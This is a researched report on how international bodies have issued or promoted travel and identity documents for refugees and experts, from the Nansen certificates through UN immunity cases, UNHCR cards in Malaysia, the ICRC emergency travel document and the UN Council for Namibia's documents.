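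UN telegrams did not reach Mazilu, and the UN's information centre in Bucharest could not find him. Romania called the matter an internal affair and refused to allow a visit. Mazilu managed to send his report out in instalments through various channels, and the UN published it in July 1989. By then a UN council had asked the International Court of Justice whether section 22 applied to him.

Romania argued that an occasional rapporteur was not an expert on mission, and that experts had no privileges under section 22 in the country where they lived until they left on a journey for the UN. The International Court of Justice unanimously decided that section 22 applied. Its *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* (1989) bases expert status on the nature of the task, so an expert may be unpaid, may have no contract and need not travel. Experts can also rely on their immunities against their own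 state, unless that state has made a valid reservation to section 22.

Romania had also claimed that Mazilu was too ill to do the work, and the Romanian who took his seat on the Sub-Commission had offered to write the report. The Court answered that it was up to the UN whether to keep him. A government therefore cannot end an expert's status by declaring them unfit or proposing a replacement.

This makes the status fairly easy to give. An inspectorate with a similar rule could ask a reporter to write a technical study, and if the task were genuine, the reporter would have a good claim to expert status. But the status did not get Mazilu out of Romania. The UN had not asked the Court which privileges he had or whether Romania had violated them, and the opinion was not binding. Romania's government fell a week later, so it is hard to know whether the opinion would have changed its behaviour.

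The second case concerned Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer whom the UN had appointed to investigate threats to the independence of judges. In November 1995 a legal magazine quoted him as saying that one Malaysian case looked like a glaring example of "judge-choosing". Two companies sued him for defamation, and three more lawsuits followed. The Secretary-General found that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his UN work and was immune, but the Malaysian government did not pass this finding on to its courts. According to the International Court of Justice's *Immunity from Legal Process* (1999), Malaysia's highest court dismissed him as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". In 1998 he received two bills for legal costs totaling about $215,000.

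That description would fit many reporters, and it did not decide the matter. In April 1999 the International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy and that he was immune from legal process for what he had said in the interview (*Court says that Mr. Cumaraswamy is entitled to immunity from legal process*, 1999). Malaysia, unlike Romania, had accepted that the Court's opinion would be decisive.

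Cumaraswamy waited almost three and a half years after the interview for this answer, even though he was a prominent lawyer and had the Secretary-General's support. He and Mazilu also had their UN tasks before their troubles began, whereas a reporter usually makes the disclosure before any appointment. Section 22 covers what an expert says or does during the mission, so a later appointment could not make the original disclosure immune.

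### What happens when the appointment ends?

Officials have to return their laissez-passers when they leave their jobs, and the UN cancels the documents. The 2021 procedure strongly recommends that employers withhold a departing official's final pay until they have the laissez-passer back. If the official has not returned it within 30 days of leaving, the employer normally has to file an incident report. An official who moves to another UN body may keep the laissez-passer only if the gap between jobs is no longer than 30 days and the new job also requires travel.

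A certificate normally lasts no longer than the holder's service agreement or mission, although the UN can allow another six months if official travel requires it. A staff member's permission to live in the host state generally depends on the job as well. An organization could keep renewing a reporter's contract, but it would need work for them and money to pay them for as long as the danger lasted, which might be decades.

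After a mission ends, experts keep their immunity for what they said and did during it. Their protection from arrest ends with the mission, so a government that wants to punish them for something else can wait until then to arrest them.

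## Who issued the Nansen passports?

Between the two world wars, many refugees travelled on Nansen passports. The government of the country where the refugee lived issued the passport. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, designed it, persuaded governments to use it and later sold a stamp to go on it. If the League had issued the passports itself, as people often say it did, they would be a strong precedent for an organization that wanted to give travel documents to people who are not its staff.

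The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees' *Preparatory Documents concerning the adoption of an Identity and Travel Document* (1946) gives a detailed account of who issued the passports. Governments had founded the Committee in 1938 to help people leave Nazi Germany, and in early 1945 its staff reviewed the League's record because they were designing a new travel document. They noted that "issue" can mean either handing the document to the refugee or giving it legal value. Different authorities could do each, but under all the interwar agreements the country of residence did both.

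### The certificate of 1922

The Soviet government had declared that the Russian refugees had lost their nationality, so they could not go home or get Russian passports. Many were in countries bordering Russia, and Germany had taken in several hundred thousand. The host countries were in an economic crisis and did not want the refugees to stay indefinitely. They had better prospects of work further away, but they lacked the papers to travel there. A host country could easily issue its own papers. A Prussian law of 1892 already allowed passports for stateless people in certain cases, and Austria had a "passport for aliens". But the countries where the refugees wanted to go usually did not recognize such papers.

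In August 1921 the League of Nations appointed Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian polar explorer, as High Commissioner for Russian refugees. He proposed a standard identity certificate in March 1922. The League's Council, its executive body, referred the idea to governments, but their replies did not show enough support for the Council to adopt a resolution. A committee of private relief organizations then urged Nansen to call the conference France had suggested. Governments met in Geneva from 3 to 5 July and drew up the League's *Arrangement with respect to the issue of certificates of identity* (1922).

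The certificate was for Russian refugees who applied for it. A group of Russian lawyers had argued that authorities should not force it on people who already had adequate papers. Only the issuing state could renew it while the refugee lived there, and it became invalid if the holder entered Russia. It had to be written in French as well as the issuing authority's language. Destitute refugees normally paid nothing for it. The certificate did not override any state's laws on the control of foreigners.

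By the Committee's count, 53 countries adopted the certificate, including Germany, which was not yet a League member. A government only had to notify the League's Secretary-General to join, but it is less clear what it promised by joining. The Committee's staff described nearly all the interwar arrangements as "Arrangement-recommendations". The arrangements often used phrases such as "the Conference recommends", and a government that signed one arguably gave it only moral support. The 1922 arrangement did not contain a clause in which governments recognized each other's certificates.

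States had therefore promised less for the Nansen certificate than they later promised for the UN laissez-passer. Even so, the governments that met again in 1926 spoke of "excellent results", according to the League of Nations' *Arrangement of 12 May 1926 relating to the Issue of Identity Certificates* (1926). Governments had little reason to resist the certificate, because host countries wanted refugees to be able to move on and it did not oblige any destination country to let them in.

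The League's name became attached to the certificate partly because of Nansen and partly because of a stamp that the High Commissioner issued to raise money. From 1926, refugees who could afford it were supposed to pay five gold francs a year for the stamp. The national authority put it on the certificate or on a residence paper and then cancelled the stamp. The proceeds went into a fund to transport and settle refugees.

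### Crossing a border and coming back

A refugee with the 1922 certificate could enter another country if that country's consulate either put a visa on the certificate or accepted it as proof of identity and issued a new one that allowed the holder to cross the border. States along the route would grant transit visas, subject to their own rules, once the refugee had a visa for the final destination. A Russian in Berlin who hoped to sail to Argentina from a French port therefore had to get an Argentine visa before a French transit visa.

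Refugees who left the issuing country could return only if its authorities had given special permission and written it on the certificate. This suited host governments that wanted refugees to emigrate. But many states were unwilling to put entry visas on papers that did not guarantee return, so refugees could not easily travel to look for a permanent home in Europe.

Governments closed this gap slowly. In May 1924 Nansen drew up a similar plan for about 320,000 Armenian refugees. It still gave no automatic right of return, but it recommended that governments allow return unless they had special reasons not to, and the form had a space for the permission. Participating governments would also recognize each other's certificates. No government asked for a conference, so the League's Council treated the plan as an arrangement and invited governments to accept it. This was the closest the League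 came to creating the document by itself, but states still issued the certificates.

In 1926 a conference reversed the rule by approving the principle of giving refugees a return visa when they left, although governments could make exceptions in special cases. Two years later another conference recommended printing on the certificate that it was valid for the return journey. The convention of October 1933 made issuing the certificates a treaty obligation. The certificates had to be valid for at least a year and to authorize exit and return, and holders could go back without asking a consul.

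The Committee's staff argued that even the 1933 right was not absolute, because states could still make exceptions. They relied on the wording on a sample certificate from 1935, which is rather indirect evidence of what governments had agreed two years earlier.

The Committee counted the countries that adopted or ratified each agreement, or in one case signed it:

| Agreement | Refugees covered | Countries | Could the holder return? |
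|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 arrangement | Russian | 53 | Only with special permission |
| 1924 arrangement | Armenian | 35 | Only with special permission, which governments should normally give |
| 1926 arrangement | Russian and Armenian | 23 | Normally, with a return visa |
| 1928 arrangement on legal status | Russian and Armenian | 10, plus the Saar territory | Yes, on the certificate itself |
| 1933 convention | Russian, Armenian and similar groups | 8 | Yes |
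| 1935 arrangement | From the Saar | 13 | Yes, unless the certificate said otherwise |
| 1936 arrangement | From Germany | 7 | Yes, but states could limit the period |
| 1938 convention | From Germany | 3 | Yes, but states could limit the period |

(For 1926, the League of Nations listed only 20 states between which the arrangement came into force. Britain, Canada, Latvia and South Africa had signed but were not among them.)

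Fewer countries joined as the promises became stronger. The decline also had other causes, since the agreements covered different refugees and the two conventions required ratification. Nine more countries, including the United States, said they applied the 1933 convention although they had not signed it. But governments were understandably more hesitant about return. Recognizing a certificate commits a state to little, because it can still refuse the visa, while a promise of return may leave it responsible for the holder. The UN faced the same problem decades later with documents for Namibians, and made separate agreements with states on return.

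The League of Nations' *Provisional Arrangement concerning the Status of Refugees coming from Germany* (1936) also required participating countries to issue a new certificate to refugees who moved from another participating country and settled lawfully. Responsibility for the certificate thus passed between governments and did not pass to the League.

### People who still had a nationality

All these agreements covered specific groups of refugees. In April 1926 Germany proposed a similar document for anyone who could not get a national passport, and the League asked a committee of experts to prepare one. In its draft, the committee called the document a "passport" and also included people who had a nationality but could not get a passport from their own government, or who had good reasons not to ask for one.

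Governments objected to both points. The Italian delegate argued that a passport shows its holder's nationality and creates rights and duties between the holder and the state. The Netherlands refused to issue the document to people who still had a nationality, and Switzerland also opposed including them. The Netherlands reserved the right to treat as void any passport that another government gave to a Dutch national.

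This led to four recommendations in September 1927 about an "Identity and Travelling Document". They covered only people who had no nationality or a doubtful one because of the war, unsettled borders or conflicting laws. By June 1929 only 16 governments had adopted them, some with reservations. Britain and Australia said their version of the document would not mention return.

The document looked much like an ordinary passport booklet. The Committee's staff thought this would help holders with minor police officials, who might be more impressed by a booklet than by a single sheet. But the dispute over nationality matters more for protected persons in general. Someone who reports their own government usually remains its national, and in the 1920s governments were reluctant to give papers to another state's nationals because doing so could offend that state.

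The 1936 arrangement covered people who were still German nationals but lacked their government's protection. By then the reason for helping them was obvious, but only seven states signed it.

### How the United States treated the certificates

The United States accepted the certificates that the League had promoted, although it never joined the League and so had no membership duty to accept them. The heading of the U.S. State Department's *Acceptance by the United States of certificates of identity*, a set of six letters and telegrams, describes the certificates as "issued by the League of Nations" and accepted "in lieu of passports".

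The Russian financial attaché in the United States, Serge Ughet, wrote first, in September 1922. He represented the government the Bolsheviks had overthrown, which the United States still recognized. The State Department replied in October. In June 1924, ten days after Nansen's Armenian plan, the League's Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, wrote to the Secretary of State. Officials in Washington and the American minister in Switzerland then corresponded about the matter until October.

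In Europe, the practice was for national authorities to issue the certificates, so the heading names the wrong issuer. The mistake is understandable, since Drummond had raised the matter on the League's behalf. The words "in lieu of passports" matter more here, because they mean that the United States treated the certificate as a substitute for the passport a refugee could not get.

Holders still needed a visa. Congress had passed an immigration act in May 1924 that set annual quotas for many countries, so a refugee with an acceptable certificate might not get a visa.

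### What the League's representatives certified

In some countries, the League's representatives helped decide who got a certificate. The Committee's staff found that practice varied by country. In some, refugee organizations certified that an applicant was a genuine refugee from one of the groups covered. In others, the High Commissioner's local representative had to certify this, or the government issued the certificate on the representative's recommendation. Some governments relied on their own information.

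Refugees also needed other papers that a consulate would normally provide. A couple who had married in Russia before the revolution might have to prove it in France, with no Russian consulate willing to help them. Governments meeting in Geneva in June 1928 agreed that they had to define the refugees' legal status more clearly, according to the League of Nations' *Arrangement of 30 June 1928 relating to the Legal Status* (1928). It recommended that the High Commissioner's representatives certify refugees' identity, family position and civil status. They could also confirm that old documents were valid under the law of the country of origin, certify translations and vouch for a refugee's character.

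The League issued these certificates but not the Nansen passports. A marriage certificate is useful only if a registrar or court accepts it, however, and the 1928 arrangement merely recommended this system. *Clot v. Schpoliansky* (1930) concerned whether the arrangement was binding under French law. According to the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees, a French tribunal, the Commission supérieure de Cassation, held that the arrangement did not bind the governments that signed it, partly because it contained only recommendations.

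On the same day as the arrangement, France and Belgium had gone further in a separate agreement that gave the representatives' certificates legal effect. So even for simple facts about a person, the League depended on states to recognize what it certified. But the states gave up much less than they would have by accepting a travel document, because a French official who accepted a League certificate of marriage did not have to admit anyone to France.

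One source suggests that the League's representatives did more than certify facts. *Execution of Decisions Intergovernmental Conferences*, an archive's description of the League's files, states that under an accord of 30 June 1928 they could "deliver" Nansen passports. This conflicts with the Committee's finding that national authorities issued all the documents. The Committee's detailed review is probably more reliable, since the archive's description is brief and "deliver" may refer to handing over the passports. In any case, the host country's foreign ministry had to agree to each representative's appointment.

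### The proposal of 1945

The Second World War created new groups of refugees whom the old agreements did not cover. In August 1944 the Committee's member governments asked for a study of an internationally recognized document for them, including those who were stateless in fact. These people still had a nationality but lacked their government's protection, and governments had refused to cover such people in 1927.

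The staff completed a draft agreement in May 1945. They preferred a binding arrangement to another recommendation, because a government could ignore a recommendation or stop following it without notice. The Committee would tell governments which groups of refugees came within its mandate, so national officials would not have to interpret the mandate themselves. The officials would still check each applicant.

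The draft offered two versions of its first article. Text 1 kept the old practice of having governments issue the document. Under Text 2, they would issue it "on behalf of the Intergovernmental Committee". The staff did not say who had suggested this idea to the Committee.

Under Text 2, a refugee in Brussels would still have applied to the Belgian authorities, and a Belgian official would have handed over the booklet as the Committee's agent. The cover could have carried the Committee's name as its title. The booklet's international authority would have come from the Committee, and governments would have recognized the Committee's right to issue it. But the same official would have acted for Belgium when he authorized the refugee to return there, because only Belgium could promise to readmit someone.

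The staff thought a single document from a single authority would look the same everywhere, so police and border officials would soon learn to recognize it. They also thought issuing a travel document suited a body whose job was to protect refugees.

The first advantage was probably not large. Governments had to follow the same sample booklet under either text, so Text 1 could also have produced a fairly uniform document. Text 2 would not have made the document easier to use at a border either, since both versions of the draft required participating governments to recognize it.

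Text 2 would have mattered more as a precedent, because states would have accepted that an organization could be the legal source of a travel document for people who were not its officials. Text 2 might also have given holders a clearer claim to the Committee's help abroad. Under the draft, the document did not entitle them to protection from the issuing country's consuls, and the first page of the sample booklet placed them "under the protection" of the Committee instead. But the proposal did not settle what would happen if the Committee wanted a refugee to have the document and the government refused to issue it.

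The staff also considered governments that would not issue the document, which they expected in parts of the Western Hemisphere. They suggested that such governments could promise only to recognize documents that others had issued. This would have been useful in countries that expected to receive refugees from Europe but did not want to produce a special booklet for people leaving again.

### What the experts chose, and the London agreement

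Experts from seven governments, chaired by the British official C. D. Carew Robinson, discussed the draft in London at the end of August 1945. The experts kept most of the draft but chose the older approach to issuing the document. Their version of the first article has it "issued by the Contracting Parties" and does not mention issuing it on the Committee's behalf.

The experts' report does not explain why they rejected Text 2, but it does explain other changes. They dropped "identity" from the title so that nobody would confuse the document with the identity certificates that countries gave to foreigners. To show the document's international character and origin, they also stated on the cover that governments had concluded the arrangement "under the auspices" of the Committee, which therefore kept its name on the booklet without becoming the issuer.

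The experts also changed the first page from saying that the holder was "placed under the protection" of the Committee to saying that the holder "comes within the mandate" of it. They did not discuss this change separately in their report, which described the remaining amendments as purely technical. The new wording is still weaker, especially for a refugee who might show it to a police officer.

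The reasons for rejecting Text 2 are a matter of guesswork, but some are plausible. The staff had called issuing a travel document an attribute of state sovereignty, and the experts represented governments. The document would normally entitle its holder to return to the issuing country, so that country had a strong interest in controlling who received it. To deal with this, the staff had separated the return visa from the rest of the document, but a government might have preferred to control the whole booklet. The Committee was also a poor choice for a permanent issuer, because governments might soon replace it.

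Twenty-four governments met in London in October 1946 to settle the final text. Fifteen signed the agreement, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *15 governments will issue recognized travel documents for stateless refugees*. Under Article 1, printed in the United Nations' *Final Act of the Intergovernmental Conference* (1947), the document "shall be issued by the Contracting Governments" to refugees who are the Committee's concern, provided they are staying lawfully in the country and meet certain other conditions. Article 9 requires each participating government to recognize documents issued under the agreement. Under Article 10, a destination country puts a visa on the document if it is prepared to admit the refugee.

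States thus control issuing, recognition and entry as separate matters under the agreement. According to the text on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, the document does not affect the holder's nationality or entitle them to protection from the issuing country's diplomats and consuls.

The agreement came into force on 13 January 1947. The UK Parliament's *Agreement of the Intergovernmental Conference on the Adoption of a Travel Document* lists parties as varied as China, Liberia and Pakistan. Australia, Canada and Poland attended the conference but are not on the list. Australia and Canada admitted large numbers of displaced people after the war, so a country could be an important destination without being bound by the treaty to recognize the document.

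The drafters expected the Committee to disappear, so Article 20 provided that any organization that took over its functions would also take its place in the agreement. The International Refugee Organization did so in 1947. Because governments had issued the documents, holders at least did not lose their issuing authority when the Committee closed. The 1951 Refugee Convention also left states to issue refugees' travel documents.

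## What papers do refugee agencies and the Red Cross issue today?

States still issue most papers for refugees, as the 1951 Refugee Convention requires, but UNHCR and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fill some of the gaps. UNHCR registers refugees and gives many of them identity cards, which help where police officers and clerks accept them. The ICRC issues a one-way travel document, but only after governments have agreed to the journey.

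### What the Convention requires of states

Articles 27 and 28 of the Convention make states responsible for refugees' identity papers and travel documents. Only refugees who are staying lawfully in a country are entitled to a travel document, but the state may give one to any other refugee on its territory. Neither article helps people who are still in their own country, because they are not refugees under the Convention until they leave. States can also limit these duties by making reservations to either article when they join the Convention.

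Only Article 25 gives an international organization a role. It lets "an international authority", which it doesn't name, issue lesser certificates such as marriage certificates, and it obliges officials to give them credence. These certificates therefore have firmer support than the League of Nations' certificates had in 1928, when most governments had only recommended such a system.

But Article 25 also provides that it does not affect Articles 27 and 28, which make issuing identity papers and travel documents the state's job. An organization therefore cannot use Article 25 to claim that job.

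UNHCR's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees* reprints the Convention's schedule of rules for the travel document, along with a specimen. The document is valid for one or two years and may not cost more than the cheapest national passport. Other parties to the Convention must recognize it. They must also give a transit visa to a holder who has a visa for the final destination, unless they would refuse any foreigner on the same grounds.

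Under paragraph 13 of the schedule, the issuing state must normally readmit the holder for as long as the document is valid, although it may require some formalities. It may set a shorter period for return in exceptional cases, or where it has allowed the refugee to stay only for a fixed time. It must set that period when it issues the document and allow at least three months. A consulate considering a visa can therefore see how long the holder has to return. The specimen has a line for this, stating that the holder "is authorized to return to" the issuing country. An organization could not fill in that line because it has no country to name.

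A refugee whose document expires abroad may have trouble getting back. The schedule lets specially authorized consuls extend a document by up to six months. In a report on what makes these documents usable, the Global Compact on Refugees (2025), a UN framework for sharing responsibility for refugees, recommends that holders be able to renew them at a consulate or embassy without returning to the issuing country.

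### What UNHCR issues

UNHCR prefers governments to issue refugees' identity papers too. UNHCR's *Implementing registration within an identity management framework* tells its offices to press for cards from the national registry, with the same design as citizens' cards. If a government is willing but lacks the means, UNHCR can provide equipment or advice. If the two register refugees together, the card should preferably carry only the government's logo. UNHCR uses its logo alone only if the government will not allow its own to be used, and even then it seeks the authorities' consent to issue the card.

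UNHCR probably has an implied power to issue such cards without the host government's permission, but it works on that country's territory and needs the government's cooperation. Parties to the Convention promise to cooperate with UNHCR, but the Convention does not specifically require them to accept its cards.

UNHCR records the people it registers in its database and then gives them some proof of registration. Where UNHCR itself decides asylum claims, applicants get a certificate that lasts up to a year and that UNHCR can extend. Those it recognizes as refugees get a card or a refugee certificate. UNHCR usually reserves the cards for them to save money. It is unlikely to start giving cards to others soon, since UNHCR's *Note on international protection* (2026) describes a "severe funding crisis".

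A typical card shows the holder's name, sex, date of birth and photograph, along with a unique number and a general statement of rights. A hologram makes it harder to forge. UNHCR advises its offices not to print the holder's ethnicity, which could expose them to discrimination. It also keeps identity cards separate from ration cards, which often cover a whole family, because thieves have less reason to steal a card that does not entitle anyone to food.

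UNHCR describes the card as proof of identity and of refugee status "according to UNHCR". A government may disagree about that status. According to *Refugee recognition*, an article in Forced Migration Review, UNHCR gave most Syrian asylum seekers in Lebanon a refugee certificate after a short interview, and tensions grew as their numbers rose. The Lebanese government told UNHCR to stop registering Syrians in 2015.

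### At a border and at a bank

A UNHCR card is not a travel document. In *ICRC travel document*, a speech to a conference on passport standards, Dubois (2012) described a 16-year-old Eritrean girl who fled fighting in Libya in March 2011. She was raped on the way to Benghazi and was at high risk of further assault in the camp there. UNHCR had recognized her as a refugee, which made her eligible for emergency resettlement abroad, but all she had was a UNHCR reference number, which she could not travel on. Within 24 hours an ICRC delegate gave her a travel document and drove her to the Egyptian border. She travelled on to a transit camp in Romania and later settled in a Western country.

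Banks must identify their customers under state rules, so a UNHCR card is useful at a bank only if both the rules and the bank accept it. According to UNHCR's *Introduction to the guidance on registration*, the benefits of identity documents similarly depend on whether public and private service providers recognize them.

Identity cards issued by a state have a better chance of being accepted. Thailand has begun issuing them to refugees from Myanmar, about 80,000 of whom live in shelters along the border. The cards link to the national civil registry, and the government intends them to help holders get jobs, health care and bank accounts (Biometric Update, *Biometric IDs help Myanmar refugees access jobs and services in Thailand*). In Cameroon, a government programme had given biometric identification to 25,000 of the country's roughly 430,000 refugees by March 2025. UNHCR welcomed the programme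 and listed banking among the services that such a card makes available.

### Malaysia's reliance on UNHCR, and its end

Malaysia let UNHCR register refugees for decades, although it has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and its law criminalizes all irregular entry and stay. About 215,600 refugees and asylum seekers were registered with UNHCR there at the end of February 2026, roughly 194,000 of them from Myanmar, according to Outlook India's *Malaysia Asks UNHCR To Temporarily Cease Registration Of Refugees*.

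The government relied considerably on this register. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia* (2026) describes an unpublished policy, Directive No. 23 of the National Security Council, that allowed refugees registered with UNHCR to stay on humanitarian grounds. In effect, UNHCR helped decide whom the state would tolerate, although it had no treaty rights over refugees in Malaysia. UNHCR also provided an app for checking whether a card was genuine.

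The UNHCR card did not reliably protect its holder at a police check, however. According to an opinion column in Malaysiakini, *UNHCR registration suspension causing fear and uncertainty*, the card protects holders from unjust detention and gives them access to subsidized medical care. But a Myanmar activist told Human Rights Watch that the authorities also detained cardholders and told them, "The card is just a card, we can break it any time we want." In 2021 Malaysia deported more than 1,000 Myanmar nationals by ship despite a court order to stop. Rights groups said the deportees included refugees registered with UNHCR, Outlook India reported.

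Both accounts are plausible. The card had no legal status, so an officer could respect or ignore it. A holder could not easily appeal to a policy that the government had never published.

In January 2026 Malaysia introduced its own Refugee Registration Document. The home minister told parliament it would become the only recognized document for refugees and that UNHCR's role would shrink to resettlement. In June the head of immigration said the government no longer relied solely on UNHCR's figures, which he believed were too low, according to Malay Mail's *Actual number of refugees in Malaysia higher than UNHCR’s 200,000 figure* (2026). In July a deputy minister said the Cabinet had told UNHCR to pause refugee registration. He said the new system would let the state manage its data "without relying on the records of any foreign entities", according to Malay Mail's *No new refugee registrations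 for now as Malaysia reviews management process* (2026).

On 18 November UNHCR said that its Malaysian office had stopped registering and documenting refugees. The office would continue to help with resettlement and urgent cases, according to The Straits Times' *UNHCR halts refugee registration in Malaysia*. UNHCR said it fully supported the government's efforts, which is consistent with its long-held position that registration is the state's job.

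Forgery seems to be only part of the explanation. Officials had said they needed to curb fake documents, but police had recorded only one case of UNHCR card forgery in Kuala Lumpur, involving six people, according to Malaysiakini's *Home Ministry*. The ministry also wanted an official biometric database and closer monitoring of refugees.

Malaysia's own card comes with an immigration pass, so it gives holders legal permission to stay, which UNHCR's card never did. But holders must remain in the state where they registered unless the immigration director of another state approves a move in writing. The card is not a travel document and does not lead to permanent residence. Only refugees who were in Malaysia before 1 January 2023 are eligible.

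The first phase covered 4,010 people in immigration detention, and the government had approved 78 of them for cards by 28 October, according to the Malaysiakini column. A refugee who arrived after the cut-off and has not yet registered with UNHCR has no obvious way to get either card.

### The Red Cross travel document

The ICRC is a private Swiss association, not an intergovernmental body, but states have given it humanitarian tasks under the Geneva Conventions. The Conventions do not expressly mention a travel document. Dubois, speaking for the ICRC, derived its right to issue one from its role of protecting prisoners and civilians in war. His argument resembles the implied-powers reasoning that international organizations rely on.

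The ICRC created its emergency travel document in 1945 for prisoners of war and internees whose captors had released them without papers. Many had no consulate to turn to and needed a paper to show the authorities who could send them home. Today refugees, stateless people and vulnerable migrants also use it to go home, join their families or reach a country that has offered them refuge.

The ICRC issues its travel document only if the applicant has no valid passport and cannot get any other document for the journey, including a permit from the destination country. The destination and any transit countries must have granted visas or promised to. If the applicant needs permission to leave, the country of departure must also have promised it. UNHCR or the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, often makes these arrangements and asks the ICRC for the document as the last step.

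These conditions largely avoid the problem of recognition. Interpol printed its document and then tried to persuade governments to accept it, whereas the ICRC issues its document only after the governments along the route have agreed to the journey. But the ICRC document cannot help people whom no country will admit or whose own government will not let them leave.

The document is normally valid for about three months and a single journey. It is free, and only ICRC delegates may issue it. It does not change the holder's nationality or status. The Council of the EU lists the current version in its register of travel documents with the note "Not an identity document". It gives no right of return, so after the journey the holder depends on the destination country for further papers and permission to stay.

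By 2012 about 600,000 people had travelled on ICRC emergency travel documents. The ICRC issued 51,364 of them between 2000 and 2011, to people of 121 nationalities, and the main destinations were the United States, Canada and Australia. Gentile (2018), in *ICRC Emergency Travel Document*, gives a later count of 37,994 for 2008 to 2017, about 3,800 a year. Gentile lists this low volume among the ICRC's challenges, because the organization has to keep about 80 country offices ready to issue a document they may rarely need.

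### How fugitives used it

After the Second World War, some Nazi fugitives used Red Cross documents to escape from Europe. In 1951 an ICRC delegate in Genoa issued one to Klaus Barbie, the former head of the Gestapo in Lyon, who was using the name Klaus Altmann. He had an Italian exit visa, an entry visa for Bolivia and an identity card from the Allied High Commission, the body through which the Western Allies supervised West Germany. The card described him as a mechanic from Kronstadt. Adolf Eichmann and Josef Mengele also used Red Cross papers in false names to reach Argentina.

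Dubois acknowledged that Nazis and their supporters had taken "shameless advantage" of the service, but pointed out that it had helped half a million people, mostly concentration camp survivors and refugees from Eastern Europe. He did not estimate how many fugitives had used it. Even if they were a small minority, the harm was serious, because a genuine document in a false name helped them escape justice for years. French military tribunals convicted Barbie in his absence in the 1950s, but he did not stand trial in person until 1987.

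Stricter visa conditions would not have stopped Barbie, because he already had permission to leave Italy and enter Bolivia. The ICRC had also seen an Allied identity card in his false name. American army intelligence had employed him in Germany and helped him escape, as the US government admitted in 1983. An organization that relies on states' papers to check identity can therefore repeat a false identity that a state helped create.

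The document now carries the holder's photograph and fingerprints, so officials can check that the bearer is the person who applied. By 2012 the ICRC was using numbered blanks and special inks, and kept a register of lost and stolen documents. Dubois admitted that these measures were "certainly not sufficient in today's world", and the document was not yet machine-readable. The ICRC says it has since set up a central database, and that the version issued since January 2019 follows guidance on emergency travel documents from ICAO, the UN agency behind the passport standard.

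These measures make it harder to forge a document or use someone else's, but they do less to establish whether a first-time applicant is telling the truth, because the ICRC still works from the applicant's statements and any supporting papers or references. Dubois said the ICRC relies on states to reduce the risk of false identities, and the destination country can make its own checks before granting a visa. The authorities in the applicant's home country may have the best records, but asking them about a refugee could reveal where that person is.

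## When has the United Nations issued travel documents to people who were not its staff?

The United Nations Council for Namibia issued travel documents to Namibians in exile from 1970, and the UN mission in Kosovo issued them to residents there from 2000, whereas UNHCR leaves refugees' travel documents to governments. The Council and the mission each had a claim to govern the territory concerned. The mission did govern Kosovo, but the Council never controlled any part of Namibia, so the Council's record is better evidence of what an organization can obtain from states by agreement.

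### The claim to govern Namibia

South Africa had governed South West Africa, a former German colony, under a mandate from the League of Nations. In October 1966 the UN General Assembly terminated the mandate, and in May 1967 it created a council of 11 states to administer the territory until independence. A year later the Assembly renamed the territory Namibia. South Africa refused to leave, so the council had to work from New York and from offices in other African countries.

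The Assembly can usually only make recommendations to states, so its power to do this was open to dispute. The International Court of Justice addressed the matter in an advisory opinion of June 1971, finding that South Africa's presence was illegal and that UN members had to recognize that it was illegal and avoid acts that supported it. According to the United Nations' *Article 81*, a study of UN practice in the 1970s, the Court also reaffirmed that the Council was the territory's lawful authority.

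The Council then listed what it might do as Namibia's government, including issuing visas, taking South Africa's place in treaties, drafting interim laws, registering companies and levying taxes. It carried out some of these plans energetically and found others too difficult.

By then the Council was already issuing travel documents. It had signed its first agreements on them almost a year before the Court gave its opinion, so the first governments to cooperate relied on the Assembly's resolutions rather than a judicial ruling, and presumably on their own opposition to South African rule.

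### From a "United Nations passport" to a travel document

The idea came from people abroad who said they were citizens of South West Africa, now Namibia, and applied for a "United Nations passport". The Council discussed their applications in November 1967. It could have relied on existing international arrangements for travel documents, but in February 1968 it decided in principle to issue its own. That June the General Assembly told it to continue its consultations on the matter "with a sense of urgency".

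In its report for 1969, the United Nations Council for Namibia noted that travel documents are effective only if states accept them for entry and travel. It also expected more states to accept a document that included a right of return, which the Nansen certificate of 1922 had lacked.

In December 1968 the Secretary-General asked governments to recognize the Council's documents, subject to their usual visa requirements, so governments could still refuse visas.

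The Council could not readmit anyone to Namibia, so its travel documents could carry a right of return only if another country promised to take the holder back. Most Namibians abroad lived in Tanzania and Zambia. Both governments accepted the plan in principle and asked the Council to continue the talks in their capitals with the ministers directly concerned.

In February 1969 the Council sent a small mission to Lusaka and Dar es Salaam. One question was whether the Council would issue the documents itself or have someone else do so on its behalf. The mission also consulted Namibian political groups and officials of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), who had long dealt with African refugees. One Namibian group would have preferred the UN to concentrate on people still inside the territory, but it supported the documents with minor reservations.

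The mission settled most of the issues. Zambia finally signed on 10 July 1970, and Uganda signed a similar text a week later. On 29 July the UN Security Council adopted a resolution supporting the scheme.

### What Zambia agreed to

The agreement with Zambia is an exchange of letters between the Acting Commissioner for Namibia, the Council's chief administrator, and Zambia's minister of state for home affairs. The United Nations later printed it in its legal yearbook. It has ten points:

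1. Zambia recognizes the Council's travel and identity documents as valid.
2. "In the exercise of its sovereign rights", Zambia grants a right of return to Namibians who live in Zambia, those who have first asylum there, and any others it chooses.
3. Zambia writes the right of return in the document and certifies it, for up to two years from the date of issue. It may extend this period.
4. Applications go to the Zambian government, which examines them and consults the Council. It may also consult the OAU, and it asks representatives of the Namibian people for information when needed. If Zambia grants the right of return, the Council issues the document. Zambia should normally grant it unless there are compelling reasons of national security or public order.
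5. Zambia may skip the consultation when it refuses on those grounds, and its decision is then final. It may also skip it in urgent cases if it is satisfied that the applicant is genuine and is ready to grant the right of return.
6. If Zambia refuses, the Council may still issue a document, provided that another country promises to readmit the holder or will accept the holder without such a promise.
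7. Either side may ask for a review after two years, and changes require both sides to agree.
8. Zambia will cooperate fully, in recognition of Namibia's international status and the Council's special responsibilities.
9. The Council will try to persuade other UN members to share in granting asylum and residence, so that Zambia does not carry too much of the burden because of its location.
10. The Council will give serious attention to the future welfare of Namibians in exile, which both sides considered more important than travel documents.

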